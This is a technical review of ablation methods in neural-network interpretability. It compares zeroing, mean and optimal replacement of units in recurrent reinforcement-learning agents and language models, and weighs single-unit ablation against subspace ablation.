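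Hypothesis tests need far less data than screening units one at a time, because they make fewer comparisons and removing a whole group has a larger effect. In the Sokoban agent, the two groups of 37 channels differed by about 31 points. Detecting a difference that large with 80% power takes about 40 puzzles per group, if the puzzles are independent and success rates are near 50%. Removing 59 path channels lowered the success rate by 57.6 points, or about one point per channel if the effects add up. Detecting a one-point change in a screen of all 96 channels, after correcting for 96 tests, would take about 93,000 puzzles per channel. A screen of ordinary size would have missed nearly all of these effects, and someone might have concluded that the agent's memory didn't matter.

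The two approaches work well in sequence, and the hypothesis doesn't have to come from an ablation. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained a recurrent agent to survive in a large simulated world with scattered food and predators. They could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its hidden state, and they used regression to find which units encoded its position. These analyses show that the hidden state contains this information, but not that the agent uses it.

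An ablation could test whether the agent uses the position units to find its way back to food. If it does, turning them off should stop it from returning to distant patches, but it should still eat food it can see and avoid nearby predators. Turning off the same number of other units should not produce this pattern. Total reward would be a poor measure here, because an agent that can't navigate might survive for a while by wandering. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that researchers need to examine the behaviour of intact agents too, because different strategies can earn similar rewards in a complex world.

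### Why the results cannot be pooled

In these studies, some parts of the network could be removed with little or no loss of performance, while others of the same size were critical. The location of the critical parts varied. In the virtual rat, the layers nearest the output mattered most for movement, but in the Jaco agents, the most important channels were in the first image layer. Averaging the losses across studies wouldn't resolve this difference, because the studies removed different things and measured different outcomes.

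| Study | Recurrent network | What the researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* | No | A tenth of one layer | Change in two movements |
| *How Do You Act?* | No | 5% to 90% of one layer | Return, with the intact agent at 1 |
| *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* | Yes | One image channel | Success rate |
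| Merel and colleagues | Yes | Groups of recurrent units | Tapping accuracy and visible behaviour |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Yes | Memory of 37 or 59 channels | Drop in puzzles solved |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Output of one of two controllers | Change in success, in points |
| Liu and colleagues | None described | As many weights as possible | Return between achievable limits |
| Lan and colleagues | No | Learning speed of selected neurons | Success over a series of tasks |

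The same scores can give different losses under different formulas. The intact pendulum agent had a return of −275.87. If an ablation doubled this to −551.74, the Atari study's formula would give a change of 100%. The loss would be only 23% on a scale where the intact agent scores 1 and a hypothetical minimum return of −1,500 scores 0.

Success rates have a different problem, which is that the same increase in error can lower them a lot or a little, depending on how close the intact robot was to the limit for success. The two-arm robot succeeded at tracking if its average error in a trial was no more than 20 millimetres. A lesion that raised the error from 13 to 19 millimetres would leave the trial a success, but another two millimetres would make it a failure.

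Dividing each performance loss by the number of units removed wouldn't make the studies comparable either. In the agent that swings up a pole on a cart, some blocks of 20 units were critical and most others of the same size hardly mattered, so an average loss per unit describes neither kind of block. Some studies also replaced a removed unit's activity with zero, while others used the unit's mean.

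Comparisons within a study are easier to apply to other studies because both sides share the same agent, task and scale. In the Sokoban agent, erasing the memory of 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing the memory of the 37 other channels. If other researchers reported the damage from turning off both their chosen units and random groups of the same size, readers could at least compare how well each method finds important units.

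## Whether to replace a unit's output with zero, its average or something else

Holding a unit at zero removes the information in its output, but it can also remove a constant that the rest of the network depends on. Suppose a unit always outputs 0.8, whatever is on the screen. Its weight to the logit for "left" is 2.5, so it adds 2.0 to that logit, and the output layer's learned bias of −2.0 cancels this. Together, the other units add 1 to the same logit when the ball is on the left and subtract 1 when it is on the right. The logit for "right" is always 0.

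| Unit's output | Chance of moving left, ball on the left | Chance of moving left, ball on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (intact) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Zero | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Its average, 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

When the unit's output is set to zero, the agent mostly moves right, wherever the ball is. But the unit's normal output never changed, so it carried no information about the ball.

Setting a unit's output to zero can also damage memory. If the unit adds 4 to the input of another unit's forget gate and everything else adds a total of −1, the gate's value is 0.95 and a stored value takes about 14 steps to halve. Without the 4, the gate's value drops to 0.27, and 93% of the stored value is gone after two steps.

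An LSTM unit's output affects the logits and gates only through weighted sums, so holding it at a constant $c$ is the same as deleting the unit and adding $c$ times each outgoing weight to the bias of the logit or gate that weight feeds. Replacing the output with its average therefore deletes the unit and adjusts the biases to make up for its lost average input.

This matters for the Atari maps because Sharma's team only replaced outputs with zero. If zeroing an offset unit does similar damage in every game, its column in the map will be even, so the unit will look like a general feature even though it detects nothing.

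### What zero means for different units

A rectified unit, common in image layers, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Zero is its lowest output and often a frequent one, so later layers have usually received it in training. An LSTM unit's output ranges from −1 to 1, so zero is in the middle of its range. For example, an LSTM unit might normally output −0.7 and rise to 0.1 when an enemy appears. If enemies are rare, holding the output at zero would falsely signal an enemy almost all the time, while holding it at its average, which is close to −0.7, would signal that there is none.

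Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, calculate how far a replacement is from neutral. They take two matched inputs with opposite correct answers. If a unit outputs $a$ for the current input and $a'$ for its partner, with midpoint $m = (a+a')/2$ and difference $\Delta = a'-a$, then replacing the output with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

The dose places a replacement value on a scale where 1 is the unit's normal output in a situation, −1 is its output in the paired situation, and 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither answer. Suppose a unit outputs 0.9 when the ball is on the left and 0.7 when it is on the right. Replacing its output with zero is a dose of −8 in the first situation and +8 in the second, so in both cases the network receives the signal for "right" at eight times its normal strength. An output of zero is neutral only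 if the midpoint is also zero. The average does better overall, but when a pair's two outputs are close together, even a small distance from the midpoint is a large dose.

Ahmad's team tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried more than half of its preference for the right answer. Of 81 neurons and other directions that those neurons could influence, 68 had contributions that changed roughly linearly as the dose went from 1 to −1. Most of the 68 had slopes that opposed the main neurons. Weakening the main neurons also weakened this opposition, which can look as if the network were repairing itself. The measured damage thus depends partly on the dose, which the experimenter did not deliberately choose.

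### The alternatives to zero

Each replacement answers a slightly different question about the agent.

| Replacement | Question | Timing of the unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Does the agent need the unit's output, including any offset? | Flat |
| Average over all tasks | Does it need the unit's changes, including differences between games? | Flat |
| Average within the current task | Does it need the unit's changes during this game? | Flat within a game |
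| Value from a random time step | Does it need the right value at the right moment? | Jumps from step to step |
| Another episode's outputs, replayed in order | Does it need the unit to respond to this episode? | Natural, but out of step with events |
| Least harmful constant | How well could it play with no information from the unit? | Flat |

Replacing a unit's output with its average within each game or its average over all games can give opposite results when the agent receives no game label. Suppose a unit outputs 0.8 throughout Seaquest and −0.2 throughout five other games, and the agent uses this difference to recognise Seaquest. Using the average within each game leaves the output unchanged, while using the average over all six games, about −0.03, prevents the agent from using this unit to tell which game it is playing. Running both ablations separates the unit's role in identifying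 the game from its role in responding to events within a game. The average over all games should give each game equal weight, because otherwise games with longer episodes count for more.

A unit's average output can be a value that the unit never produces. For example, a unit that spends half its time at −0.9 and half at 0.9 has an average of 0. Replacing the output with values the unit produced in other episodes avoids this, but those values can encode something false about the current episode, such as that an enemy is near.

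In a recurrent network, the order of the recorded values used to replace a unit's output matters as much as the values themselves. If a unit normally switches once per episode, drawing a new value at random at every step would make it switch constantly, and other units would store the resulting noise. Replaying a whole recorded sequence preserves the unit's usual timing, but the sequence doesn't depend on what the agent does. The output of a unit that should respond to a dodge might therefore reflect one from a different game.

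Experimenters can also replace a unit's output with the value it takes on a chosen reference input. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, clamped neurons in a digit classifier to their outputs for an all-black image. A recurrent agent would also need a reference history, since its response to a black screen depends on what came before.

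### The constant that does least harm

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that a replacement can do damage in two ways. Deletion is the loss of information that the original value carried. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which can make the network treat one input as another or put it in a state it never met in training. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they choose the constant

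$$a^* = \arg\min_a g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x), M(x))\right],$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact network's output for input $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component held at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. They start from the average and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

No replacement that ignores the input can have lower expected damage than $a^*$. If an experimenter draws the replacement $A$ at random, independently of the input, the expected damage is the average of $g(A)$. This average can't be lower than $g(a^*)$, the smallest value of $g$. Zero and the unit's mean output are special cases in which $A$ is always the same number.

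Li and Janson compared the methods on attention heads and larger blocks of GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model must complete with the right name. For the median component, substituting the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as substituting zero, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as substituting the average. They attribute the other methods' extra damage to spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later parts of the network. Spoofing would then account for almost 90% of the effect of zeroing a typical component.

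Setting a unit's output to zero removes both the information it carries and its offset, the constant amount that its average output contributes to the network. Zero is suitable for testing what happens if the unit goes silent, because the intact network does get that offset from the unit. A test of whether the agent uses information from the unit should preserve the offset, for example by replacing the output with its average.

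The proof doesn't carry over fully to a recurrent policy, where the replacement is a sequence of values, because even the best constant can do more harm than a sequence that changes over time. For example, a unit might act as a clock, rising steadily from 0 to 1 over each episode. Replaying its outputs from another episode keeps the clock running and may do no harm, but any constant stops it.

Choosing a constant by game score has two further problems. The constant with the highest average score needs a second test in new episodes, as does any unit picked for its extreme effect. A constant may also improve play, for example by making the agent fire more often, which would make the unit look harmful. Li and Janson avoid the second problem by measuring how far predictions move from the intact network's, a distance that can't be negative. For a policy, the equivalent is the difference in action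 probabilities on recorded observations, although the best constant by that measure may not give the best score. All the games should share one constant, because a separate constant for each would preserve information about which game is being played, just as the average within a task does.

### Freezing a whole memory

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* tested whether robot-arm agents used their memory at all by holding the hidden and cell states of the entire LSTM at their average values. Dai's team advised against zeros because the network might have learned to use its state as a constant offset. Setting the state to zero would then shift the inputs to later computations, and performance could fall even in an agent that remembered nothing.

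The test must have frozen the state carried over from the previous step, not the LSTM's current output. The output layer received all its input through the LSTM, so a constant LSTM output would have produced the same action at every step, and the arms could hardly have reached targets all over the test grid.

Agents trained with ordinary visuals barely needed their memory. After freezing, the Fetch agents' success rate fell by about 1 percentage point, and the Jaco agents' by 5 to 8. For agents trained with random colours and textures, the drops ranged from 16 to 33 points, with one group of Fetch agents going from 98% to 66%. The success rates before freezing match those the study gives for ordinary visuals, so training had made these agents depend on memory even in plain scenes. The test can't identify which units held the memory, because it froze them all together.

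*Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) used zeros for a similar purpose in recurrent agents that control simulated robots with different bodies. The agents earned less reward per step while their hidden state was held at zero for the first 100 steps, and recovered to their usual level afterwards. The study concludes that the hidden state encodes crucial information. That is plausible, but removing the state's average offset could produce the same dip and recovery. A run with the hidden state held at its average would help distinguish these explanations.

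Taufeeque and colleagues erased only the memory of their Sokoban network's channels, partly to keep the channels' activity closer to what it was during training.

### Silencing a module or reversing it

The choice of replacement can matter more than the finer details of the measurement. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained small policies without memory to move around grids. A penalty on long connections divided each network into modules, each of which mainly controlled movement along one axis. They then changed a module's weights either by setting them all to −50 (negative saturation), which was meant to disable the module, or by reversing their signs (negation).

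In a three-dimensional grid with moving obstacles, negating a module cut the return by 73% on average, while saturating it cut the return by 36%. Negation did more damage because the reversed module pushed the agent towards wrong moves, an extreme form of spoofing, whereas saturation only removed the module's contribution. Saturating the forward/backward module reduced forward and backward moves from 36% of all actions to 6%, and the agent could still steer along the other two axes. Negating the same module raised forward and backward moves to 84% of all actions, and nearly all of them were useless.

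The detailed returns give a slightly different figure for saturation, and in one network the order reverses.

| Policy | Intact return | Average return, module saturated | Average return, module negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D grid with obstacles | 0.77 | 0.46 (−40%) | 0.21 (−73%) |
| Go to a key, strong penalty | 0.94 | 0.37 (−61%) | 0.11 (−88%) |
| Go to a key, weak penalty | 0.99 | 0.28 (−72%) | 0.53 (−46%) |

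The modules in the last network were less separate, so a weight of −50 may have disrupted more than its own module. Each row describes one trained network, and the experiment changed weights instead of outputs, so the percentages don't transfer to LSTM units. Soligo and colleagues expect changing activations to work better in complex networks, where later parts need inputs in their usual range.

### Recent comparisons

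The 2025 and 2026 comparisons of replacement values discussed here all used transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They still help predict when the choice of value will matter in a recurrent policy.

Zero and the average give similar results when the average is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated units involved in grammar in seven language models. In five of them, the average activation was about 0.0001 or smaller, and the accuracy drops from the two replacements had correlations of at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where averages often differed clearly from zero, the correlation was 0.541. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced weights instead of outputs and found that the overall average had much the same effect as zero, because it was tiny compared with the weights it replaced.

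Replacing outputs with zero or with their average can also give similar results when the removed parts matter a lot. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing the outputs of five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on math word problems by 40.6%, and replacing them with their averages reduced it by 36.3%. That difference is smaller than the variation between random samples of problems.

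Rankings are more sensitive to the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well single ablations identify backup attention heads in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing a head's output with zero scored 0.603, barely better than chance, while resampling scored 0.691 and the average scored 0.753. All three scores are poor, which fits the general weakness of single ablations when parts are redundant.

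Replacing outputs with zero doesn't always do the most damage. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a small circuit of a transformer and replaced everything else. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with resampled values. When the study replaced the circuit instead, the results of the three methods differed by at most seven percentage points. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also kept only part of a model but found the opposite. It had to keep more components to preserve performance when it replaced the rest with zeros. So an experimenter can't correct results obtained with zeros by assuming that they exaggerate the damage by a fixed amount.

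### The case for zero

Replacing a unit's output with zero requires no reference data, and every laboratory uses the same value. An average depends on which saved copy of the agent produced it, which games the agent played and how the experimenter weighted them. Zeroing a unit is also equivalent to deleting its outgoing weights, so it is the right test for removing units from the network without adjusting anything else.

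Using zero can also give more stable results than using the average. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared the two methods on neurons in models that score chatbot answers, and used zero for its remaining experiments because the average gave more variable results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a network, but used it first and then repeated its main experiments with the average.

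In a recurrent policy, zeroing every unit first can reduce the number of tests needed. If the score doesn't change when a unit is held at zero, the agent can play as well without that unit's information while the others work. Only the units whose removal changes the score need a second test, which replaces their output with its average over all games. If 40 of 256 units need it, the second round covers 240 combinations of unit and game across six games, instead of 1,536. A unit whose effect disappears in that round was probably supplying a constant offset. If the effect remains, replaying the unit's outputs from other episodes can help show whether the agent needs the unit to respond to the current game or only to vary in its usual pattern over time.

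## Single units compared with directions in the network's activity

A single unit may be the wrong thing to remove. For example, one task may depend on the sum of two units' outputs while another depends on their difference. Turning off either unit would then disrupt both tasks and make them look inseparable, even though removing the sum would abolish only the first.

### A sum and a difference

Suppose a screen always shows a ball, which is on the left or the right, and a light, which is red or green. In task A the agent must report the ball's side, and in task B the light's colour. Let $a$ be 1 for left and −1 for right, let $b$ be 1 for red and −1 for green, and let all four combinations be equally common. Two units have the outputs

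$$h_1 = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

In task A the output layer uses the sum $h_1 + h_2$, which equals $a$. In task B it uses the difference $h_1 - h_2$, which equals $b$. If the result is zero, the agent guesses.

With unit 1 off, the sum is $h_2$, which equals $a$ when $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 when they match. The agent is therefore right when they differ, which is half the time, and guesses when they match. The same happens in task B.

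| Removed | Accuracy in task A | Accuracy in task B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Unit 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Unit 2 | 75% | 75% |
| The sum | 50% | 100% |
| The difference | 100% | 50% |

Both units have the column (1/2, 1/2) in the turn-off matrix and a variance of 0, so both look perfectly task-agnostic, even though the two tasks share nothing except the units.

Testing combinations of units doesn't help here. Turning off both units lowers performance on each task to 50%, and the drop equals the sum of the two single-unit losses. The interaction is therefore zero, and each unit's Shapley value is 25 percentage points in both tasks. This problem differs from redundancy because the single ablations measure each unit's effect correctly but still don't reveal the separation.

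To remove the sum, the experimenter subtracts the average of the two outputs from each of them, which leaves their difference unchanged. In general, if $h$ is the list of all the units' outputs and $v$ is a direction of length 1, removing that direction gives

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

Setting the component of activity along $v = (1, 0)$ to zero is ordinary ablation of unit 1, and doing the same for $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ removes the sum of the two units' activities. Turning off a unit is therefore a special case of removing any of infinitely many directions.

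### Recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks

The most direct evidence comes from recurrent networks that neuroscientists train on simple laboratory tasks, such as remembering a direction or judging which of two stimuli is stronger. These networks learned from examples with known correct outputs, not from reward. Unlike the Atari agents, they also received a label for the current task.

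Networks that learn 20 such tasks at once can develop clusters of units that are active in the same tasks. Turning off a cluster lowered performance on every task that involved a particular computation and left other tasks unaffected. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) investigated why only those tasks were affected.

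In one study, networks trained on 15 tasks reused patterns of dynamics, called dynamical motifs, across tasks. For example, tasks that require remembering a direction used the same ring of stable states, with each position on the ring representing a direction. Even much larger networks, trained without noise, shared motifs between tasks, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing.

Driscoll and colleagues found that turning off one cluster impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. In two of those tasks, it badly distorted the network's stable states during the response but not during the stimulus. The cluster served a step that several tasks shared. A matrix of turn-off effects with one row per task could show which tasks were impaired, but not that they shared this step. Driscoll and colleagues identified the step by splitting each task into periods, which would also suit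 games with distinct phases.

In these networks, the clusters lined up with units only if the units' outputs could not be negative. Driscoll and colleagues explain this by interference. Two motifs that would disturb each other need perpendicular patterns of activity, meaning that

$$h \cdot g = \sum_i h_i g_i = 0$$

for a pattern $h$ from one and a pattern $g$ from the other. If no output is negative, every term in the sum is at least zero, so the total can be zero only if no unit is active in both patterns. With a penalty on activity as well, training favours separate groups of units. If outputs can be negative, the patterns (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) are perpendicular even though both use both units. Driscoll and colleagues found similar clusters in networks whose units pass through $\tanh$, but the clusters weren't aligned with single units.

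Non-negative outputs may be only part of the explanation. In the experiments with 20 tasks, about 80% of the networks with either $\tanh$ or a rectified $\tanh$ had only two clusters, the fewest that the clustering method allowed. A rectified $\tanh$ is never negative, but it has an upper limit, which may also matter.

### Unit ablation and subspace ablation in the same network

Saha and colleagues compared the two kinds of ablation directly. They trained networks of 256 units on 11 cognitive tasks, using either $\tanh$ or softplus, a function whose output is always positive and has no upper limit. All the networks scored above 95% on every task. They mainly compared two tasks that share no computation. In Anti, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in DM1, it reports the stronger of two stimuli.

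The method runs as follows.

1. Record the hidden state $h$ at each step while the network does both tasks.
2. Learn a matrix $Q$ that converts $h$ into $z = Qh$, and divide $z$ into a block for each task and a remainder.
3. Train $Q$ so that each task's block is enough, on its own, for a simple linear readout to produce the correct answers.
4. Run the network on new trials. At every step, set one block of $z$ to zero, convert the result back with $Q^{-1}$ and let the network continue from there.

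Saha's team restricted $Q$ in different ways. If $Q$ may only reorder the units, each block is a group of whole units. If $Q$ may rotate the state, each block is a subspace, and the subspaces are perpendicular. If $Q$ may be a general linear map, the subspaces can also be at other angles. This matters if, for example, task A uses $h_1$ and task B uses $h_1 + h_2$. Setting $h_1$ to zero would damage both tasks, but a linear map can set $h_1$ to zero and add its old value to $h_2$, which preserves the sum that task B uses.

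Their double-dissociation index is

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\left(\min(\Delta_1^{\mathrm{sel}}, \Delta_2^{\mathrm{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_1^{\mathrm{col}}, \Delta_2^{\mathrm{col}}),\ 0\right),$$

where $\Delta^{\mathrm{sel}}$ is the drop in accuracy on the task that an ablation targets and $\Delta^{\mathrm{col}}$ is the drop on the other task. The index takes the smaller of the two intended drops and subtracts the larger of the two unintended ones. In the example of the ball and the light, it is $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$ for the units and $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$ for the sum and the difference. A value of 0.5 is the maximum there, because guessing is right half the time.

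| What the experimenter removes | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so a response in a random direction would be correct 20% of the time. The realistic maximum is therefore about 0.8. The softplus network comes close to this maximum after rotation, and the tanh network reaches a little over half of it with a linear map.

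The index of 0.00 means that the largest unintended drop was at least as big as the smallest intended one, not that turning off units had no effect. The researchers had assigned units to tasks by how much each unit's activity varied in each task. When an algorithm searched for a better assignment, the index rose only to 0.08.

A second experiment used ten tanh networks that received moving, coloured stimuli and had to output a decision about either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. Groups of units and rotated subspaces both gave an index near zero, whatever their size. Only the general linear map separated the two decisions, with an index of about 0.28.

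| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| The remainder | 72% | 72% |

In the last row, removing the remainder lowers the score on each decision by 15 points, so the two decisions also share something outside their fitted subspaces. The index doesn't measure this because it is calculated from those two subspaces alone. A network can therefore have clearly separable tasks and still contain activity that both tasks need.

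### Whether the fitting creates the separation

Saha and colleagues trained a matrix to separate the tasks. For 256 units, this matrix has 65,536 entries, so many that training might produce a separation in any data. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn about this kind of error in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found responses to social situations in a dead salmon. They report that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

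Ablation on held-out trials addresses part of the worry. Saha and colleagues removed each subspace on 500 new trials per task, so a map that had only memorised quirks of the training trials would fail. The training objective also measured something different, namely whether a readout could extract the answer from a subspace, while the test measured whether the network itself still gave the right answer without that subspace.

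A subspace can predict a variable accurately even when removing it barely changes the network's performance. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues also used regression to find the single direction that best predicted each variable. The direction for the cue predicted it almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.999. Removing any one of these directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing the cue direction may have had little effect because the network received the cue again at every step. For motion and colour, Saha and colleagues conclude that the computation uses more than one dimension.

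Testing on new trials doesn't rule out every advantage of a flexible map. The researchers kept the saved version of each map that did the most intended damage in an offline check, and they started flexible maps from the solution of a more restricted one. The linear results in the comparison of Anti and DM1 are also the best from all the subspace sizes and settings they tried. These choices probably raise the index for linear maps somewhat.

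The controls suggest that the effect is small. Pairs of tasks that share a computation had the same advantages, but their best index was 0.05 in the softplus network and 0.002 in the tanh network. In the motion and colour networks, Saha's team compared each fitted map with 100 random maps that stretched the state by the same amounts in different directions, and with maps refitted after shuffling the correct answers. The average index was 0.26 for the real maps, 0.001 for the random ones and 0.01 for those with shuffled answers.

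Ablation through a general linear map can also give units outputs that they never normally produce. If $h_1$ is 0.8 and $h_2$ is 0.7, adding the first value to the second unit gives 1.5, which is outside the range of $\tanh$ (−1 to 1). This form of spoofing seems more likely to damage both tasks than to look like a clean dissociation.

None of these controls uses a network whose recurrent layer has learned nothing, which would be the equivalent of a dead salmon. The agents of Wang and colleagues would be suitable, because their recurrent weights stayed random while the other layers learned. If subspace ablation separated two tasks as well in such an agent as in a fully trained one, the separation would not be evidence that training had organised the recurrent layer.

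### Selective units and important units

Choosing units by their activity would take much less computation than choosing them by ablation. In the tanh network, the activity of 30% of units varied at least three times as much in one of the two tasks as in the other. Removing groups of units chosen this way still did not impair one task while sparing the other.

Researchers have debated the same issue in image classifiers since 2018. A unit is class-selective if it responds much more strongly to one class of image, such as dogs, than to the others. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared each unit's selectivity with how much accuracy fell when that unit was ablated. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. This correlation came mostly from early layers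 and was absent in later ones. Barrett and colleagues point out that most neurons had little effect on accuracy when ablated alone, and that networks that had memorised their training images were more fragile than those that generalised well.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes conflicting replies. One group confirmed the result for single units, but selectivity seemed helpful when the group removed units cumulatively. Redundancy could explain the difference. Ukita found that removing units tuned to edge orientation did more harm than removing units with weaker tuning, so whether selectivity helps may also depend on what the units are selective for.

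Ablation can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalizing class selectivity during training. They found that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that learning it can be harmful. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity does matter in the first passes through the training data. It also reports a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which increasing selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, while reducing it made them more robust to naturalistic disturbances.

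The dispute is another reason to distrust the firing analysis for recurrent policies. Turning off units can show that a trained agent depends on task-agnostic units, but not that the agent had to develop them. Leavitt and Morcos worked around this limitation, and the training penalty that Sharma's team proposed as future work would do the same for recurrent policies.

### The case for single neurons in language models

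Several studies from 2026 argue that single neurons are the right units to study in transformers. Each transformer layer contains a block of hidden units called MLP neurons. Each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that later layers use. Many researchers had stopped studying these neurons because each seemed to respond to unrelated things.

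In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons are understandable after all. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be and still count.

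*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active for two topics that look unrelated, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it promoted the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

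Other measurements support the view that neurons are useful units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to extract features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They still found some neurons with several unrelated functions.

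Even with that result, a neuron that is easy to describe can be one of very many that a prediction depends on. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

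Ablating a single neuron may not be informative, even if the neuron is easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that selected neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

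These findings conflict less with those of Saha and colleagues than they seem to. Saha's team also analysed language models, but they looked for separate grammar and meaning subspaces in the overall representation in a late layer, averaged over the words of a sentence, rather than in the MLP neurons. They measured separation on a scale where 0 means the two subspaces match sentences by grammar equally well and 1 means complete separation. In Pythia 410M, the best groups of single coordinates scored 0.33 and a linear map scored 0.94. The MLP neurons may have clear individual functions even if the coordinates of the representation they add to do not.

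### What this suggests for LSTM policies

An LSTM unit's output is its output gate times $\tanh$ of its cell, so it has the same range as the unit outputs in the tanh networks where unit ablation failed. It is therefore reasonable to infer, though not established, that an LSTM policy could also separate its tasks along directions that don't line up with units. If so, the even columns in the Atari maps would be weak evidence of general features.

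Two other observations support this. First, in the earlier experiments with 20 tasks, the tanh networks that learned every task all had gates, as an LSTM does, and most of them still formed very few clusters. Second, an LSTM's outputs are its whole short-term signal, and every gate and the output layer take weighted sums of them. In that respect, the outputs resemble a language model's shared representation more than its MLP neurons, so the evidence for readable neurons may not apply to them.

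There is also evidence against the inference. Each LSTM cell stores its value separately, which can favor keeping a memory in one unit during training. In the language model of Lakretz and colleagues, unit 776 held such a memory for plural subjects. Unlike Atari agents, the cognitive networks received task labels and correct answers, and their tasks used similar stimuli. Different Atari games show different images, which could activate different units from the start.

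Subspace ablation is also harder to interpret in an LSTM, because the gates act on each unit separately. Suppose two cells both hold 1.0 and the experimenter removes the sum of their outputs at every step. If their output gates are equal, the outputs are equal too, and nothing remains after the ablation. If the gates are 0.9 and 0.5, the outputs are 0.69 and 0.38, and their difference of about 0.30 remains. The rest of the network then still receives part of what the experimenter meant to remove, which doesn't happen when the experimenter hides a single unit's output.

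Researchers could test the inference in the agents described in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, which have an LSTM and choose among four "direction" actions and four "state" actions. The study used regression to find the ten units most closely related to each kind of action, plus ten related to neither as a control. It zeroed the hidden and cell states of each group and ran 2,000 trials with only direction actions and 2,000 with only state actions.

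To compare groups of ten units with directions in the activity of a policy trained by reward, one could fit a ten-dimensional subspace to each kind of action and remove it on the same trials. If the subspaces gave a much higher double-dissociation index on new trials, single units would be the wrong level of description for that policy. Similar scores would suggest that the policy's functions align with units.

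An Atari agent has no correct answers to fit, but an experimenter could use the intact agent's action probabilities instead. The experimenter would record these probabilities in two games, find a subspace for each game that is enough to reproduce them, and then remove one subspace at a time in new episodes. Saha and colleagues leave open how to divide a network's state among more than two tasks, so six games would need 15 pairwise comparisons.
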